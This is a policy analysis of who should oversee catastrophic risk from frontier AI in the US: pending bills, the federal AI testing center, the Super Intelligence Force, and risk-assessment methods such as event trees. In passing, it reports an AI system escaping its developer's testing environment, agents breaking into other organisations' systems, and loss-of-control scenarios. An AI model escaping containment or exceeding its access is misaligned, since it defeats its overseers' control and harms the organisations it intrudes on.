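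### The argument from binding powers

The sponsors explain their designs but don't set out a general argument for a dedicated overseer. The version below is a reconstruction from the framework and the bills:

1. The hazard comes from a few private developers.
2. Reducing it requires binding duties before release.
3. A coordinator cannot impose such duties.

Congress should therefore create a dedicated overseer.

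The first premise describes a real difference between AI and most other catastrophic risks. A new virus can emerge on any of thousands of farms, and licensing cannot prevent a volcanic eruption. Frontier models come from what Representative Scott Franklin calls a "handful of companies" in Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), a press release for a later bill, so a small office could get to know all of them.

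The number of companies covered, however, depends on where Congress sets the threshold. MIRI noted in its letter that the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability halves about every eight months. If that rate held, a model that took 10^26 operations to train in April 2024 would take about 6 × 10^24, a sixteenth as much, in December 2026. A fixed threshold would miss that model, but lowering it enough to catch the model would also bring in many more developers, and the office would need more staff. An American fine would also have little effect on a foreign company whose model is already free to download, even though the December 2024 bill covered any model that people in the United States could use.

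The premise is still true enough for new frontier models, where dangerous abilities are likely to appear first. It becomes less true as older abilities spread to smaller developers, and protection then depends more on defenses that other agencies run, such as hospitals and network security.

The best evidence for the second premise concerns models that anyone can download. Developers often train models further to refuse dangerous requests. MIRI pointed out that a user with the model can quickly and cheaply undo this training, and that nobody can recall the copies, so a check after release would come too late. The case is weaker for a model that stays on the developer's own computers, because the company can withdraw or restrict it when problems appear.

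An opponent could accept all this and still prefer voluntary testing, which is the present policy. Under President Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026, developers can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners. The order rules out mandatory licensing. A voluntary system can work quickly and doesn't require a new law, but a developer that expects a bad result has the most reason to decline testing, and the government can't require it.

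Another alternative is liability, under which a company pays for the harm its model causes. Liability gives companies a reason to be careful without requiring officials to approve each product. It is limited for extreme risks because a catastrophe could cost far more than everything the company owns. Liability can therefore supplement duties that apply before release, but it is a poor substitute for them.

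If anything, the second premise doesn't go far enough. Representative Erin Houchin said in a release from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office that in July 2026 an advanced AI system "broke out of its own developer's testing environment". A review triggered by the developer's plan to release the model might not have begun by then. The December 2024 bill required precautions during training, but only against the five weapon risks, and its power to prohibit applied only when a model left the developer's custody.

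The third premise is true of the coordinator under the 2022 Act but not of every coordinator. CFIUS, for example, brings departments together and can also impose conditions on companies, because Congress authorized it to. The senators' first option was a coordinating body with the power to license AI models.

The argument therefore establishes that some official needs both legal power over developers and the technical staff to use it well, but not that this official must be independent of a general coordinator. If health officials learned that a terrorist group was trying to design a pathogen, a coordinator could tell the AI regulator to examine models' biological abilities first and make sure it received the intelligence. The regulator would still run the tests and sign any order against a developer. Many regulators already work inside a larger department, and under the December 2024 bill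 the Secretary of Commerce could have overruled the AI office on appeal.

Making one office both coordinator and AI regulator could also cause practical problems. Companies challenge regulators in court, so a regulator has to document each decision with that in mind. A coordinator who licensed AI models could spend much of the week on those disputes and have little time for pandemics or nuclear war. Other agencies might also be slower to share doubts with a coordinator whom a company's lawyers could question about them. This favors a separate regulator, which could still take its priorities from the coordinator.

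### The bills of 2025 and 2026

Three later bills show how unsettled the choice of overseer remains. The table includes the 2024 bill for comparison.

| Bill | Overseer | Power to block a release | Risks covered | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preserving American Dominance in AI Act (2024) | New office in Commerce | Yes, after a review | Chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear, cyber | Defunct |
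| Hawley–Blumenthal bill (2025) | New testing program in Energy | Only if the developer refuses to take part | Loss of control, deception, weapons, infrastructure, harm to civil liberties and jobs | Not passed; sponsors sought a vote in September |
| FRONTIER Act (2026) | New Under Secretary in Commerce, with licensed private verifiers | Yes, by emergency order from the Secretary | Weapons, unsupervised attacks or crimes, evasion of control | Not passed; one sponsor is rewriting it |
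| American AI Security Act (2026) | NSA, under rules from Commerce | Yes, if the developer ignores NSA recommendations and the review is on time | Cyber, chemical, biological, radiological | Referred to two House committees in November |

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938) on September 29, 2025. It would give the Secretary of Energy 90 days to start a program that tests models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers would have to take part and hand over code, training data and the model itself on request. Those that refused could not release their models and would face a fine of at least $1 million a day, which was the maximum the office could impose under the 2024 bill.

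The program would have far more access than the 2024 office but less power to act on what it found. A developer that cooperates could release its model even if the tests went badly. The Energy Department would write a report on the risks and recommend ways to contain them. Within 360 days it would also have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, which could propose a new office or agency. Congress would thus have evidence before choosing a permanent overseer. The bill also calls for options, including nationalization, if artificial superintelligence seems likely to arise. Artificial superintelligence here means AI that matches or exceeds people at most mental tasks and might escape their control.

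Hawley and Blumenthal filled the gap that MIRI had identified, but their definition of a loss-of-control scenario is perhaps too broad. It includes any case in which a system behaves contrary to its instructions, so an ordinary software bug would qualify. A count that included every such bug would not help Congress assess extreme risk. The definition of a covered model is too rigid, because the Secretary could change it only if Congress enacted a resolution of approval.

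By September 2026 the bill was almost a year old and its sponsors were still pressing for a vote. In a letter to congressional leaders, they argued that "industry-led evaluations are not enough" (quoted in Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). House Speaker Mike Johnson warned against burdensome rules, and President Trump dismissed the fear of an AI takeover as a hoax.

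The House's main proposal began as a draft of nearly 270 pages, the Great American AI Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June 2026. Among many other provisions, it would have given the federal AI testing center a basis in law, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported a safety group's objection that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

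Obernolte and Trahan then turned the part on frontier models into a separate bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925), and introduced it with four colleagues on July 23, 2026. An Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, appointed by the Secretary, would write the rules. The bill does not mention Senate confirmation for this official, which the 2024 bill required.

The duties it imposes depend on a developer's size. A "large" developer has revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI over the previous three years. It must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it and pay for an independent audit every year. A "very large" developer has revenue above $5 billion and has spent at least $10 billion. It must also undergo assessments by private organizations licensed by the Under Secretary. An organization can lose its license if the models it approved turn out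 to be too dangerous, unless it had flagged the problem and the developer failed to fix it.

The standard is difficult for the verifiers to apply. A developer has done enough when a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks, taking into account how likely and how large each is. RAND studied the whole field and could not put a credible probability on AI catastrophe. A verifier would have to judge such a probability for a single company's models, and two competent verifiers could easily disagree.

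The FRONTIER Act also sets a much lower bar for catastrophe than the 2022 Act does. Its definition covers a foreseeable risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve help with a weapon, a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades control. An AI regulator and an all-hazards coordinator could therefore both work on "catastrophic risk" but mean quite different events by it. The Under Secretary may raise the Act's threshold for models but not lower it, although MIRI's figures on training efficiency suggest that it should come down.

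Obernolte's office lists risk plans, audits, incident reports and assessments among the bill's requirements, but no license before release. According to BillTrack50, a legislation tracker, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model's development or release if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The Secretary could therefore act on a model still inside the company, which the 2024 bill's power to prohibit would not allow. Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) adds that the developer could seek a quick hearing at which the Secretary would have to justify the order. Each violation would carry a penalty of up to $10 million per day.

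According to Trahan's office, one clause would make the emergency power the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. If Congress later created an all-hazards coordinator and left this clause unchanged, the coordinator could bring alarming evidence to the Secretary of Commerce but could not act on it against the developer. The clause would spare companies conflicting orders from different agencies, but it would also leave the decision to the Secretary alone, whose department exists partly to promote American business.

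In August, Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, reported that Representative Suhas Subramanyam, one of the bill's sponsors, wanted to add rules on containing models after the incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, and wanted a committee to take up the bill in September. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act*, a record from that month, shows no action after the bill was referred to two committees on the day it was introduced.

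Trahan is now rewriting it and may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not signed on to the changes, according to a Politico report summarized in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The new version would require more reporting of safety incidents and add disclosure and audits for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. Such work happens inside companies, so a review tied to release could miss it.

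The rewrite Trahan outlined on November 19 would also let stricter state laws survive, as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) explains. The July version would have barred states from imposing new duties on frontier developers in risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. Under the rewrite, states could still step in if the federal overseer turned out to be weak or slow. The full text of the rewrite was not yet public at the end of November.

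Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced the American AI Security Act on November 10, 2026. Their bill would instead have Commerce write the regulations and the NSA, an intelligence agency within the Defense Department, examine the models. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that developers would have to give the NSA access to a model before its first release and again before releasing a substantially modified version. Gottheimer argues that outside testing organizations can help developers but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace a government review.

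The NSA would have 30 days to review a model, extendable once by another 30, whereas the 2024 office would have had 90. The developer would generally have to follow the NSA's recommendations before release, but could proceed if the government missed the deadline. The shorter period protects companies from agency delays, but it also means that if the NSA is short of staff, a dangerous model could be released without anyone having decided it was safe.

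The NSA is a sensible place to test whether a model can break into computer networks, but a less obvious place to judge whether it can help someone grow a virus, which would require help from other agencies. The NSA may also have mixed motives, because it collects intelligence from foreign networks and could find a use for the same abilities it is supposed to guard against. New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public* and MeriTalk both describe the reviews as covering cyberattacks and chemical, biological and radiological weapons. Neither mentions loss of control, which MIRI had criticized the senators for omitting two and a half years earlier.

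This bill and the Hawley–Blumenthal bill would both give oversight of frontier AI to a department or agency with an older mission, rather than to a new AI office or an all-hazards coordinator. Neither bill would connect that oversight to a common assessment of catastrophic risks. Their sponsors chose these bodies for their secure facilities, cleared staff and technical skill, which a new AI office would need years to build and an all-hazards coordinator might never have.

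Any bill that Congress doesn't pass by January 3, 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced. Obernolte hopes to get the House bill through before then, according to *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026) in the Russian newspaper Vedomosti. He has little time because his co-author is preparing a different version for the next House, which her party will control. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring finds support in both parties for mandatory rules on frontier models but considers the scope and timing of any law uncertain, because the President's party will no longer control Congress.

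## The AI bodies the executive branch has built

While Congress debated who should oversee frontier AI, two administrations set up AI bodies without a new law. The Biden administration created an office that tests models. The Trump administration kept that office, renamed it twice and added a White House task force to coordinate AI policy.

### The federal AI testing center

The center began as the US AI Safety Institute. According to the EA Crux Project's wiki entry *US AI Safety Institute*, it was announced at the UK AI Safety Summit in November 2023 and had a first budget of $10 million. The institute grew out of Biden's executive order on AI, not an act of Congress. By November 2024, according to MeriTalk's *NIST AISI Establishes New Taskforce*, members of Congress were trying to write the institute into law because Trump, who had just won the election, might revoke the order.

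The companies that voluntarily shared details of their models with the institute also promised to follow the Biden administration's guidelines on testing and transparency, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). A company could have backed out of that promise without breaking the law.

In November 2024 the institute formed and chaired a taskforce, Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS), to draw on weapons specialists elsewhere in government. MeriTalk lists the first members as the Defense Department, the Energy Department with ten of its national laboratories, Homeland Security and the National Institutes of Health. They planned to develop tests together, jointly assess national-security risks and try to provoke models into dangerous behavior (red-teaming). TRAINS is some evidence that an AI body can borrow knowledge of other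 hazards without belonging to an all-hazards office, but the announcement describes plans, not results.

In June 2025 the institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, dropping "safety" from its name. The title of the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* calls the new center "pro-innovation" and "pro-science". ASME's *Commerce Department Launches New Center to Guide AI Standards and Security* quotes the department's complaint that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security".

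The center's work changed less than the language used to describe it. It would still evaluate commercial models for national-security risks, and it would also examine foreign systems and represent the United States in international talks on AI governance. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, responded fairly favorably in the group's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. He took the focus on security flaws and model evaluation as a sign that the administration saw innovation and security as compatible, and he urged lawmakers to give the center enough resources and authority.

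The 2026 change was even smaller. On September 29, Trump signed an executive order telling agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" in most official documents, as STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026) explains. The testing center is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Its mission statement, on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, still begins by describing it as industry's main point of contact in the government for testing and joint research. Purdue University's *National Institute of Standards and Technology*, a partner's page from before the change, has the same sentence with "AI" instead of "SI". The new name doesn't mean the center has moved on to a more advanced technology.

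### What the center publishes

In April 2026 the center evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model that anyone can download. Around the same time, NIST listed a research agreement with the nonprofit OpenMined and an arrangement to help the General Services Administration evaluate AI that federal agencies buy. It also listed a paper on problems that arise after a system is in use.

In November the Associated Press reported that the center had stopped publishing its research. Members of Congress had begun asking in August why its public reports on the safety of certain AI systems had suddenly ended. But the center's news list includes a NIST item on GLM-5.3, which the Chinese company Z.ai released on August 14, and another with advice on handling incidents during training and evaluation. The second item uses the center's newest name, so it dates from the autumn.

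The center therefore still publishes some findings. Both models named in these lists are Chinese and free to download, so the center can test them without anyone's permission. It needs an American developer's cooperation to test an unreleased model, and a developer that expects a bad public grade may share less. Both accounts would be right if the center now withheld only its findings on American models, but neither the AP nor NIST confirms this.

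Even a center that published everything would have trouble evaluating AI agents. Sayash Kapoor, who studies how to evaluate them, told the Associated Press that older methods check only the final answer, such as whether an agent booked the right flight. A tester who doesn't look at every step could miss a huge mistake. For extreme risks, the steps may matter more than the answer. An agent that broke into another company's computers to complete its task would pass the older kind of test.

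### Money, staff and a reporting line

The center receives about $10 million a year, roughly one-eighth of its UK counterpart's budget, according to the Associated Press. If the wiki entry is right about the center's first budget, its funding hasn't grown since March 2024.

It also lacks a permanent leader. In April 2026 the administration hired a director and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST now also serves as acting director.

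Other experienced people have left too. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who helped invent one of the main techniques for training chatbots, was the center's head of safety from 2024 to 2026. *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Wiblin, 2026) reports that he still advises the center, but also sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board and on the committee that governs safety across OpenAI. He therefore advises the government's tester while helping oversee a company whose models it may test. Such overlaps are hard to avoid when so few people have the expertise, and an all-hazards coordinator that hired its own AI staff would face the same shortage.

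The AP's most disputed finding comes from two former officials, who said anonymously that the center's officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. The story doesn't name the office, and the White House didn't answer specific questions about the center.

Some critics worry that officials could alter or mute the center's findings, including those on cybersecurity and bioweapons, to suit the technology industry. An informal line makes this easier because it may leave no record of who asked for a change. An acting director, in a post that has changed hands twice this year, may also be in a weak position to refuse.

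Others think the center could gain prominence, and perhaps more money, if it were closer to the President. For example, if testers at NIST found that a model could break into the computers that run a power grid, their warning would have to pass through the Commerce Department before it reached anyone who could call the company's chief executive with the President's backing. A White House office could arrange that call the same afternoon.

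Both readings can be true, since a tester can gain influence and lose independence. If the center published more, outsiders could compare its results with those of universities and other governments, which would help them judge how much of each had happened. But the center is publishing less, which leaves them little to compare, and the extra money is still only hoped for. The fear about independence is therefore better supported for now. An all-hazards coordinator in the White House would not remove that fear, because the testers would still answer to a political appointee.

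### The bill to put the center into law

The House Science Committee voted unanimously on June 25, 2026 for a bill by Representative Obernolte that would give the center a basis in law. The bill would authorize $20 million a year from fiscal 2027 through 2032, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), but Congress would still have to provide the money in a separate bill.

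Obernolte considered his own figure too low. He offered an amendment for $100 million a year and another to lift a cap on how many technical experts the center could hire, then withdrew both because nobody yet knew the right numbers. The committee's chairman also supported more money but didn't want the question to hold up the bill.

The bill's figure and its sponsor's preferred sum differ fivefold, and the right amount depends on what Congress wants the center to do. Twenty million dollars might pay for evaluations of a few models a year. It would cover little of the work if the center also had to develop tests for agents, check every major release and keep up with several developers that each spend billions. The bill would also rename the center again, to the Center for AI Security and Innovation. Like the other bills, it will lapse if this Congress doesn't pass it.

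### Access by invitation

Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026 tells agencies to develop a framework for voluntary government access to new models. The order allows at most 30 days of access, so a developer could offer a week or nothing. MeriTalk notes that the order rules out mandatory licenses, preclearance and permits. If the testers find something alarming, they can tell the developer and ask it to wait.

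That can still be useful, depending on the danger. Much of the White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* deals with software flaws. It provides for a clearinghouse in which agencies, AI companies and critical infrastructure operators would coordinate their searches for flaws, confirm the ones they find, decide which to fix first and distribute the patches. Agencies also had to look for grant money for using AI to detect flaws, and the government's personnel office had 60 days to expand hiring of cybersecurity specialists.

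Suppose a new model is unusually good at finding weaknesses in hospital software. With a few weeks' head start, defenders could use it to find and repair many of those weaknesses before criminals had a comparable model. The government would have reduced the risk without delaying the release. A head start would help less with a model that helped people design pathogens, since nobody can develop and distribute a vaccine in 30 days. The main protection would be stronger safeguards or a delayed release, and the government would need the developer's consent for either.

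A second voluntary arrangement followed on September 29, when executives from Google, xAI, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?*, the accord's main elements are outside reviews, risk assessments and internal checks on what models can do, and it seems to carry no legal force. The companies agreed to let independent auditors assess whether their systems work as designed. They also promised to try to keep their tools from breaking into computer systems in unintended ways, as Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* reports.

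These audits can't replace the center's tests. An auditor who asks whether a model works as its designers intended is looking for accidents and loss of control. A model can pass that audit and still be dangerous, because it may do exactly what a terrorist asks. The center's tests measure dangerous abilities, so they cover that gap if the center has access to the model.

The accord also leaves the companies in control of outside evaluation. The Associated Press points out that they can limit what evaluators see and can dispense with their evaluations. The administration hasn't explained how it will monitor compliance. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology nonprofit, told the AP he wonders what role government testing has if the largest companies set up their own systems and hire their own evaluators.

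### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on social media on October 4, 2026. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads it. His three deputies are Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*.

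Politico obtained the Force's charter, and N1's Croatian report *Trump formirao posebne "Snage za superinteligenciju"* summarizes Politico's account. The Force's members include officials from the NSA and the Department of Health and Human Services. It covers AI threats to finance, energy, transport, agriculture and emergency services, and the charter singles out biosecurity and the water supply. Its work therefore involves nearly as many departments as an all-hazards coordinator's would, but it covers only dangers that involve AI.

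The Force has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and on what the federal government should do about them. The deadline is about February 1, 2027, counting from the announcement. A new Congress will have convened by then, so the report could influence which AI bills sponsors reintroduce. The Force itself also lasts 120 days, although Wiles can extend its term or move its functions to another agency.

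One of the Force's tasks, which bears directly on extreme risk, is to review how the government learns of breaches, hacks and other AI incidents, and recommend improvements to the federal response under existing legal powers. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* adds that the charter calls for the Force to examine whether the law should require AI companies to report breaches, hacking incidents and attempts to get around safeguards. Such a general reporting duty would probably need an act of Congress. Trump has rejected calls for more regulation, so it isn't clear that he would accept a recommendation to create one.

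At its first meeting, in October, the Force agreed to work on cybersecurity, biosecurity and "model control and accountability". The last item presumably includes loss of control, which the 2024 Senate framework left out. According to NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*, the members also decided to commission the President's science and technology advisers to study the risks. They plan to develop ways for companies to warn the government early about breaches and other problems. The White House said they didn't discuss any new laws or rules.

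The administration has not disclosed a budget for the Force or any power for it to regulate companies. El Cronista also found nothing that would let the Force enforce the September accord. Some of the Force's leaders have legal powers through their other jobs. Ferguson's commission, for example, can investigate companies that deceive consumers. But those powers predate the Force and don't cover most of what a frontier developer does before releasing a model.

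The Justice Department then set up its own task force in a memorandum dated October 13, which it made public on November 5. According to National Law Review, the task force will organize the department's civil and criminal cases involving AI, keep investigations from conflicting and recommend enforcement priorities. It will also be the main point of contact with the Super Intelligence Force. On request, prosecutors are supposed to notify the task force when they seek to open an AI investigation and before they seek charges. Lawyers writing in the review expect this step to slow investigations.

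The memorandum concentrates on misuse by foreign governments, criminal organizations, and people or companies that commit fraud and other crimes. This focus suits a department of prosecutors but offers less protection against accidents and loss of control.

### A coordinator for AI alone

The Super Intelligence Force has the narrow scope of an AI regulator and the limited power of a general coordinator. People debating where AI risk belongs can easily overlook this combination if they consider only those two options.

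| | AI alone | All catastrophic risks |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinates agencies | The Super Intelligence Force | An all-hazards coordinator, which doesn't exist |
| Sets binding rules for companies | An AI regulator, which Congress has not created | A general regulator, which none of the recent AI bills would create |

This weakens a common reason for putting AI under a general office. AI risk cuts across many departments, so somebody has to bring them together, but that person doesn't also need to be responsible for asteroids and volcanoes. The Force already includes health, defense and intelligence officials. The President also listens to it, which may not be true of the Secretary of Homeland Security.

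A coordinator for AI alone can't settle how much attention AI deserves compared with other hazards. For example, the Force might want the government's virologists to spend the winter on pathogens that AI could help design, while health officials want them to work on a new strain of flu. Clayton can argue for the AI work, but he has no duty to weigh it against the flu, so the decision would go to the President or his chief of staff. If every major hazard had its own task force, the chief of staff would become the all-hazards coordinator by default, without the staff or time to do the job well.

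All four of the Force's leaders run large organizations, as do the officials in charge under the 2022 Act. Clayton oversees the country's intelligence agencies and can give AI only part of his week. A full-time official with a small staff might accomplish more, whether covering AI alone or all hazards.

### Leadership and safety in one mandate

Trump told the Force to keep the United States the world leader in AI while protecting Americans' interests. The administration sees no conflict between the two. The White House website *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives* says that the country is in a race and intends to win, and that whoever builds the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and gain the economic and security rewards. Clayton told the Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high", according to Cybernews.

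On this view, falling behind China is one of the main dangers, and heavy regulation would make it more likely, so a body that protects America's lead also makes Americans safer. The argument is reasonable where the threat is a rival government with better AI, but it is much weaker for loss of control, because a system that escapes its developer is just as dangerous when the developer is American. OpenAI and Anthropic, the companies that reported in 2026 that their agents had broken into other organizations' systems, are both American.

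The argument also makes no distinction between heavy and light regulation. A licensing system could delay a model by months, and a company might reasonably fear falling behind a Chinese competitor. Requiring companies to report a serious breach to the government within a few days would be far less of a burden. Officials could therefore accept the goal of AI leadership and still support some binding rules.

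The same work often serves both goals. Better security keeps foreign spies from stealing American models, and tests of Chinese models show American buyers what they are getting. The goals conflict when an American model does badly in a test shortly before its release. The mandate doesn't state which goal comes first in that case, but officials can guess from the President's priorities. CNN's *Trump announces leadership of AI task force* (2026) reports that he has made clear he ranks outpacing China above growing public concerns about AI.

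Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice told the Associated Press that the choice of Clayton and Michael makes model safety a national-security matter, decided in secret and at the executive's discretion. He fears that privacy, consumer protection and civil rights will suffer. Outlook India's *Trump Names Jay Clayton To Lead New ‘Super Intelligence Force’ On AI* cites a Washington Post report that intelligence agencies had wanted a larger role in evaluating advanced models. These agencies know a great deal about foreign hackers and weapons programs, which could help with evaluations, but they publish little.

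Representative Trahan, whose bill would set binding rules, complained that the Force had no durable strategy backed by Congress. The Hindustan Times reports that Representative Gottheimer questioned whether it would produce real protections or only good publicity. Both sponsor rival plans, so their doubts aren't surprising, but the Force does lack legal power.

Clayton's model is the Federal Reserve and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which he once chaired, where regulators worked out ways of managing risk together with the industry. The comparison supports his critics' case more than his own, because those regulators can penalize banks and brokers that don't cooperate. AI companies that disappoint the Force face no comparable penalty.

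A coordinator can reasonably hold both goals, because somebody close to the President has to weigh the benefits of AI against its dangers. But a testing center answers factual questions, such as whether a model can help a novice make a weapon, and its answers shouldn't depend on how badly the government wants American companies to win. Car-safety officials can publish poor crash results without worrying about whether American cars sell. The double mandate therefore does more harm at the center than at the Force, and an informal line from the testers to the White House makes it harder to keep the two apart.

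## Whether expertise carries over from other risks

Testing, coordinating and planning for AI all need specialists, and few of them work for the government. One case for an all-hazards coordinator is that people who study pandemics, dams or nuclear accidents already know much of what work on AI requires. Reconstructed, the argument has three premises:

1. Catastrophic risks share the same analytical problems, because the events are rare, the data are thin and the consequences are severe.
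2. The methods for handling these problems are general, so they also work for AI.
3. One pool of specialists is cheaper and better than a separate group for each risk.

The first premise mostly holds, but AI is unusually easy to test. A tester can run the same model a hundred times in a week, while a volcanologist can't set off a supereruption to study it. Researchers have a lot of data on what models can do, but almost none on how often those capabilities lead to mass harm. Any method borrowed from another field has to use the capability data to estimate the likelihood of harm.

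### Three methods from other industries

Koessler and Schuett (2023), in *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, reviewed ten techniques from finance, aviation, nuclear power and biological laboratories. They expected risk managers in those industries to find many of them obvious, which supports the second premise. But they chose techniques that suit AI and left out those that engineers first developed to judge hardware reliability. They also warned that the ten would not be enough, and that companies should test their models for dangerous capabilities too.

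Structured expert judgment turns specialists' opinions into estimates that other people can examine. In one version, the Delphi technique, a facilitator asks each expert separately for a forecast, shows the group the answers and the reasons, and invites everyone to revise. Because the experts can stay anonymous, the most senior person has less influence on the result. A facilitator who has done this for earthquakes could do it for AI with little retraining, provided someone else chose the experts and helped write the questions.

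Forecasters can be tested more easily on AI than on some other catastrophic risks. Someone who predicts what next year's models can do will know within a year whether they were right, while a volcanologist who misjudges the chance of a supereruption will probably never find out. An office could track forecasters' accuracy and give more weight to the better ones. These records would be less useful for judging who is right about catastrophe, since a person can predict a model's abilities well and still have no idea what a terrorist will do with them.

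Scenario analysis means working forward from the present to several possible futures and looking for the dangers in each. Governments often turn scenarios into exercises. In September 2025, about 80 people from government, industry, universities and civil society met at the Capitol to discuss advanced AI. The Federation of American Scientists' report on the meeting, *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026), lists more wargaming and contingency planning among its policy options, with scenarios for misuse, loss of control and military escalation.

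People who run pandemic exercises know how to keep players from assuming away the hard parts, and how to record what went wrong. But the virus in those exercises spreads by rules that epidemiologists understand fairly well. In an exercise about loss of control, somebody has to decide what the AI system does when its operators try to shut it down. If that person is guessing, the players may not be practicing for how a real system would behave.

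Probabilistic risk assessment is the most mathematical of the three methods. Analysts trace the sequences of events that could end in disaster, then estimate how likely each one is and how bad the result would be. The method became prominent during the Apollo program, and nuclear engineers use it to estimate the chance of damage to a reactor's core.

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) changes the method in several ways. In its version, the assessor starts from what the AI system can do, what it knows and what it has access to, whereas a nuclear assessor can start from a list of pumps and valves. The AI assessor then traces how each of these could harm society, places likelihood and severity in broad bands, such as powers of ten, and records the assumptions behind each choice.

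Expertise from other risks can't make up for the lack of known failure rates in AI. An engineer can combine the known failure rates of generators and transformers to estimate how often a grid will fail, but a neural network can't be divided into parts with known rates. It can also change with each round of training and fail in ways its designers never considered. Wisakanto and colleagues compare assessing such a system to modeling a control system whose logic could rewrite itself while running.

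Broad bands reflect the uncertainty here better than exact figures do, but they don't add evidence. Two careful assessors could still put the same danger in bands a hundredfold apart. They could at least compare their written assumptions to see where they disagree, which they couldn't do with the survey medians in RAND's assessment.

### Two event trees

An event tree is a simple form of probabilistic risk assessment. The analyst lists the steps that lead to a disaster, estimates the chance of each one given that the earlier steps have happened, and multiplies these probabilities together. The tables show one branch from each of two event trees, with illustrative probabilities.

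The first is for a dam failure in a given year.

| Step | Illustrative probability | Source of the number |
|---|---|---|
| A flood arrives that requires every spillway gate | 1 in 100 | River and rainfall records |
| A gate fails to open | 1 in 50 | Inspection and repair records |
| Water flows over the dam and breaches it | 3 in 10 | Engineers' judgment, informed by past failures |
| The warning reaches the town below too late | 1 in 10 | Drills and past evacuations |

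The product is 0.01 × 0.02 × 0.3 × 0.1, or 6 in a million per year.

The second tree is for the year after a developer releases a model that someone might use against a power company.

| Step | Illustrative probability | Source of the number |
|---|---|---|
| The model can carry out most of such an attack | 1 in 2 | Tests, plus judgment about real networks |
| An attacker gets past its safeguards and uses it | 1 in 5 | Some tests of safeguards; mostly judgment |
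| The attack defeats the company's defenders | 1 in 20 | Mostly judgment, since most records are of attacks by people |
| The blackout lasts long enough to kill many people | 1 in 10 | Past blackouts and models of the grid |

This product is 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.05 × 0.1, or 1 in 2,000.

For the dam, only the third number depends mainly on judgment. If it is wrong by a factor of three in either direction, the answer ranges from 2 to 18 in a million, a factor of 9. For the model, both the second and third numbers depend mainly on judgment. If both are wrong by a factor of three in the same direction, the answer ranges from about 1 in 18,000 to about 1 in 220, a factor of 81. The model's range is wider even though the experts were equally good in both cases.

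Even the first number for the model is less reliable than it looks. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) explains that a successful test establishes a lower bound on what the model can do. It is much less clear how well an ability carries over to a different setting.

The AI tree also relies on the attack following the steps the analyst laid out. But unlike floodwater, an attacker can look for weak points, and one who can't get into one power company will try another. Koessler and Schuett suspect that event trees alone are too simple for catastrophic AI risk, which also depends on how technical, economic and political factors interact. Analysts can add branches for these interactions, but only for the ones they think of.

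The second premise is therefore half right. The procedures used for other risks carry over to AI, but applying them requires numbers that nobody in the older fields has.

### What it takes to test a frontier model

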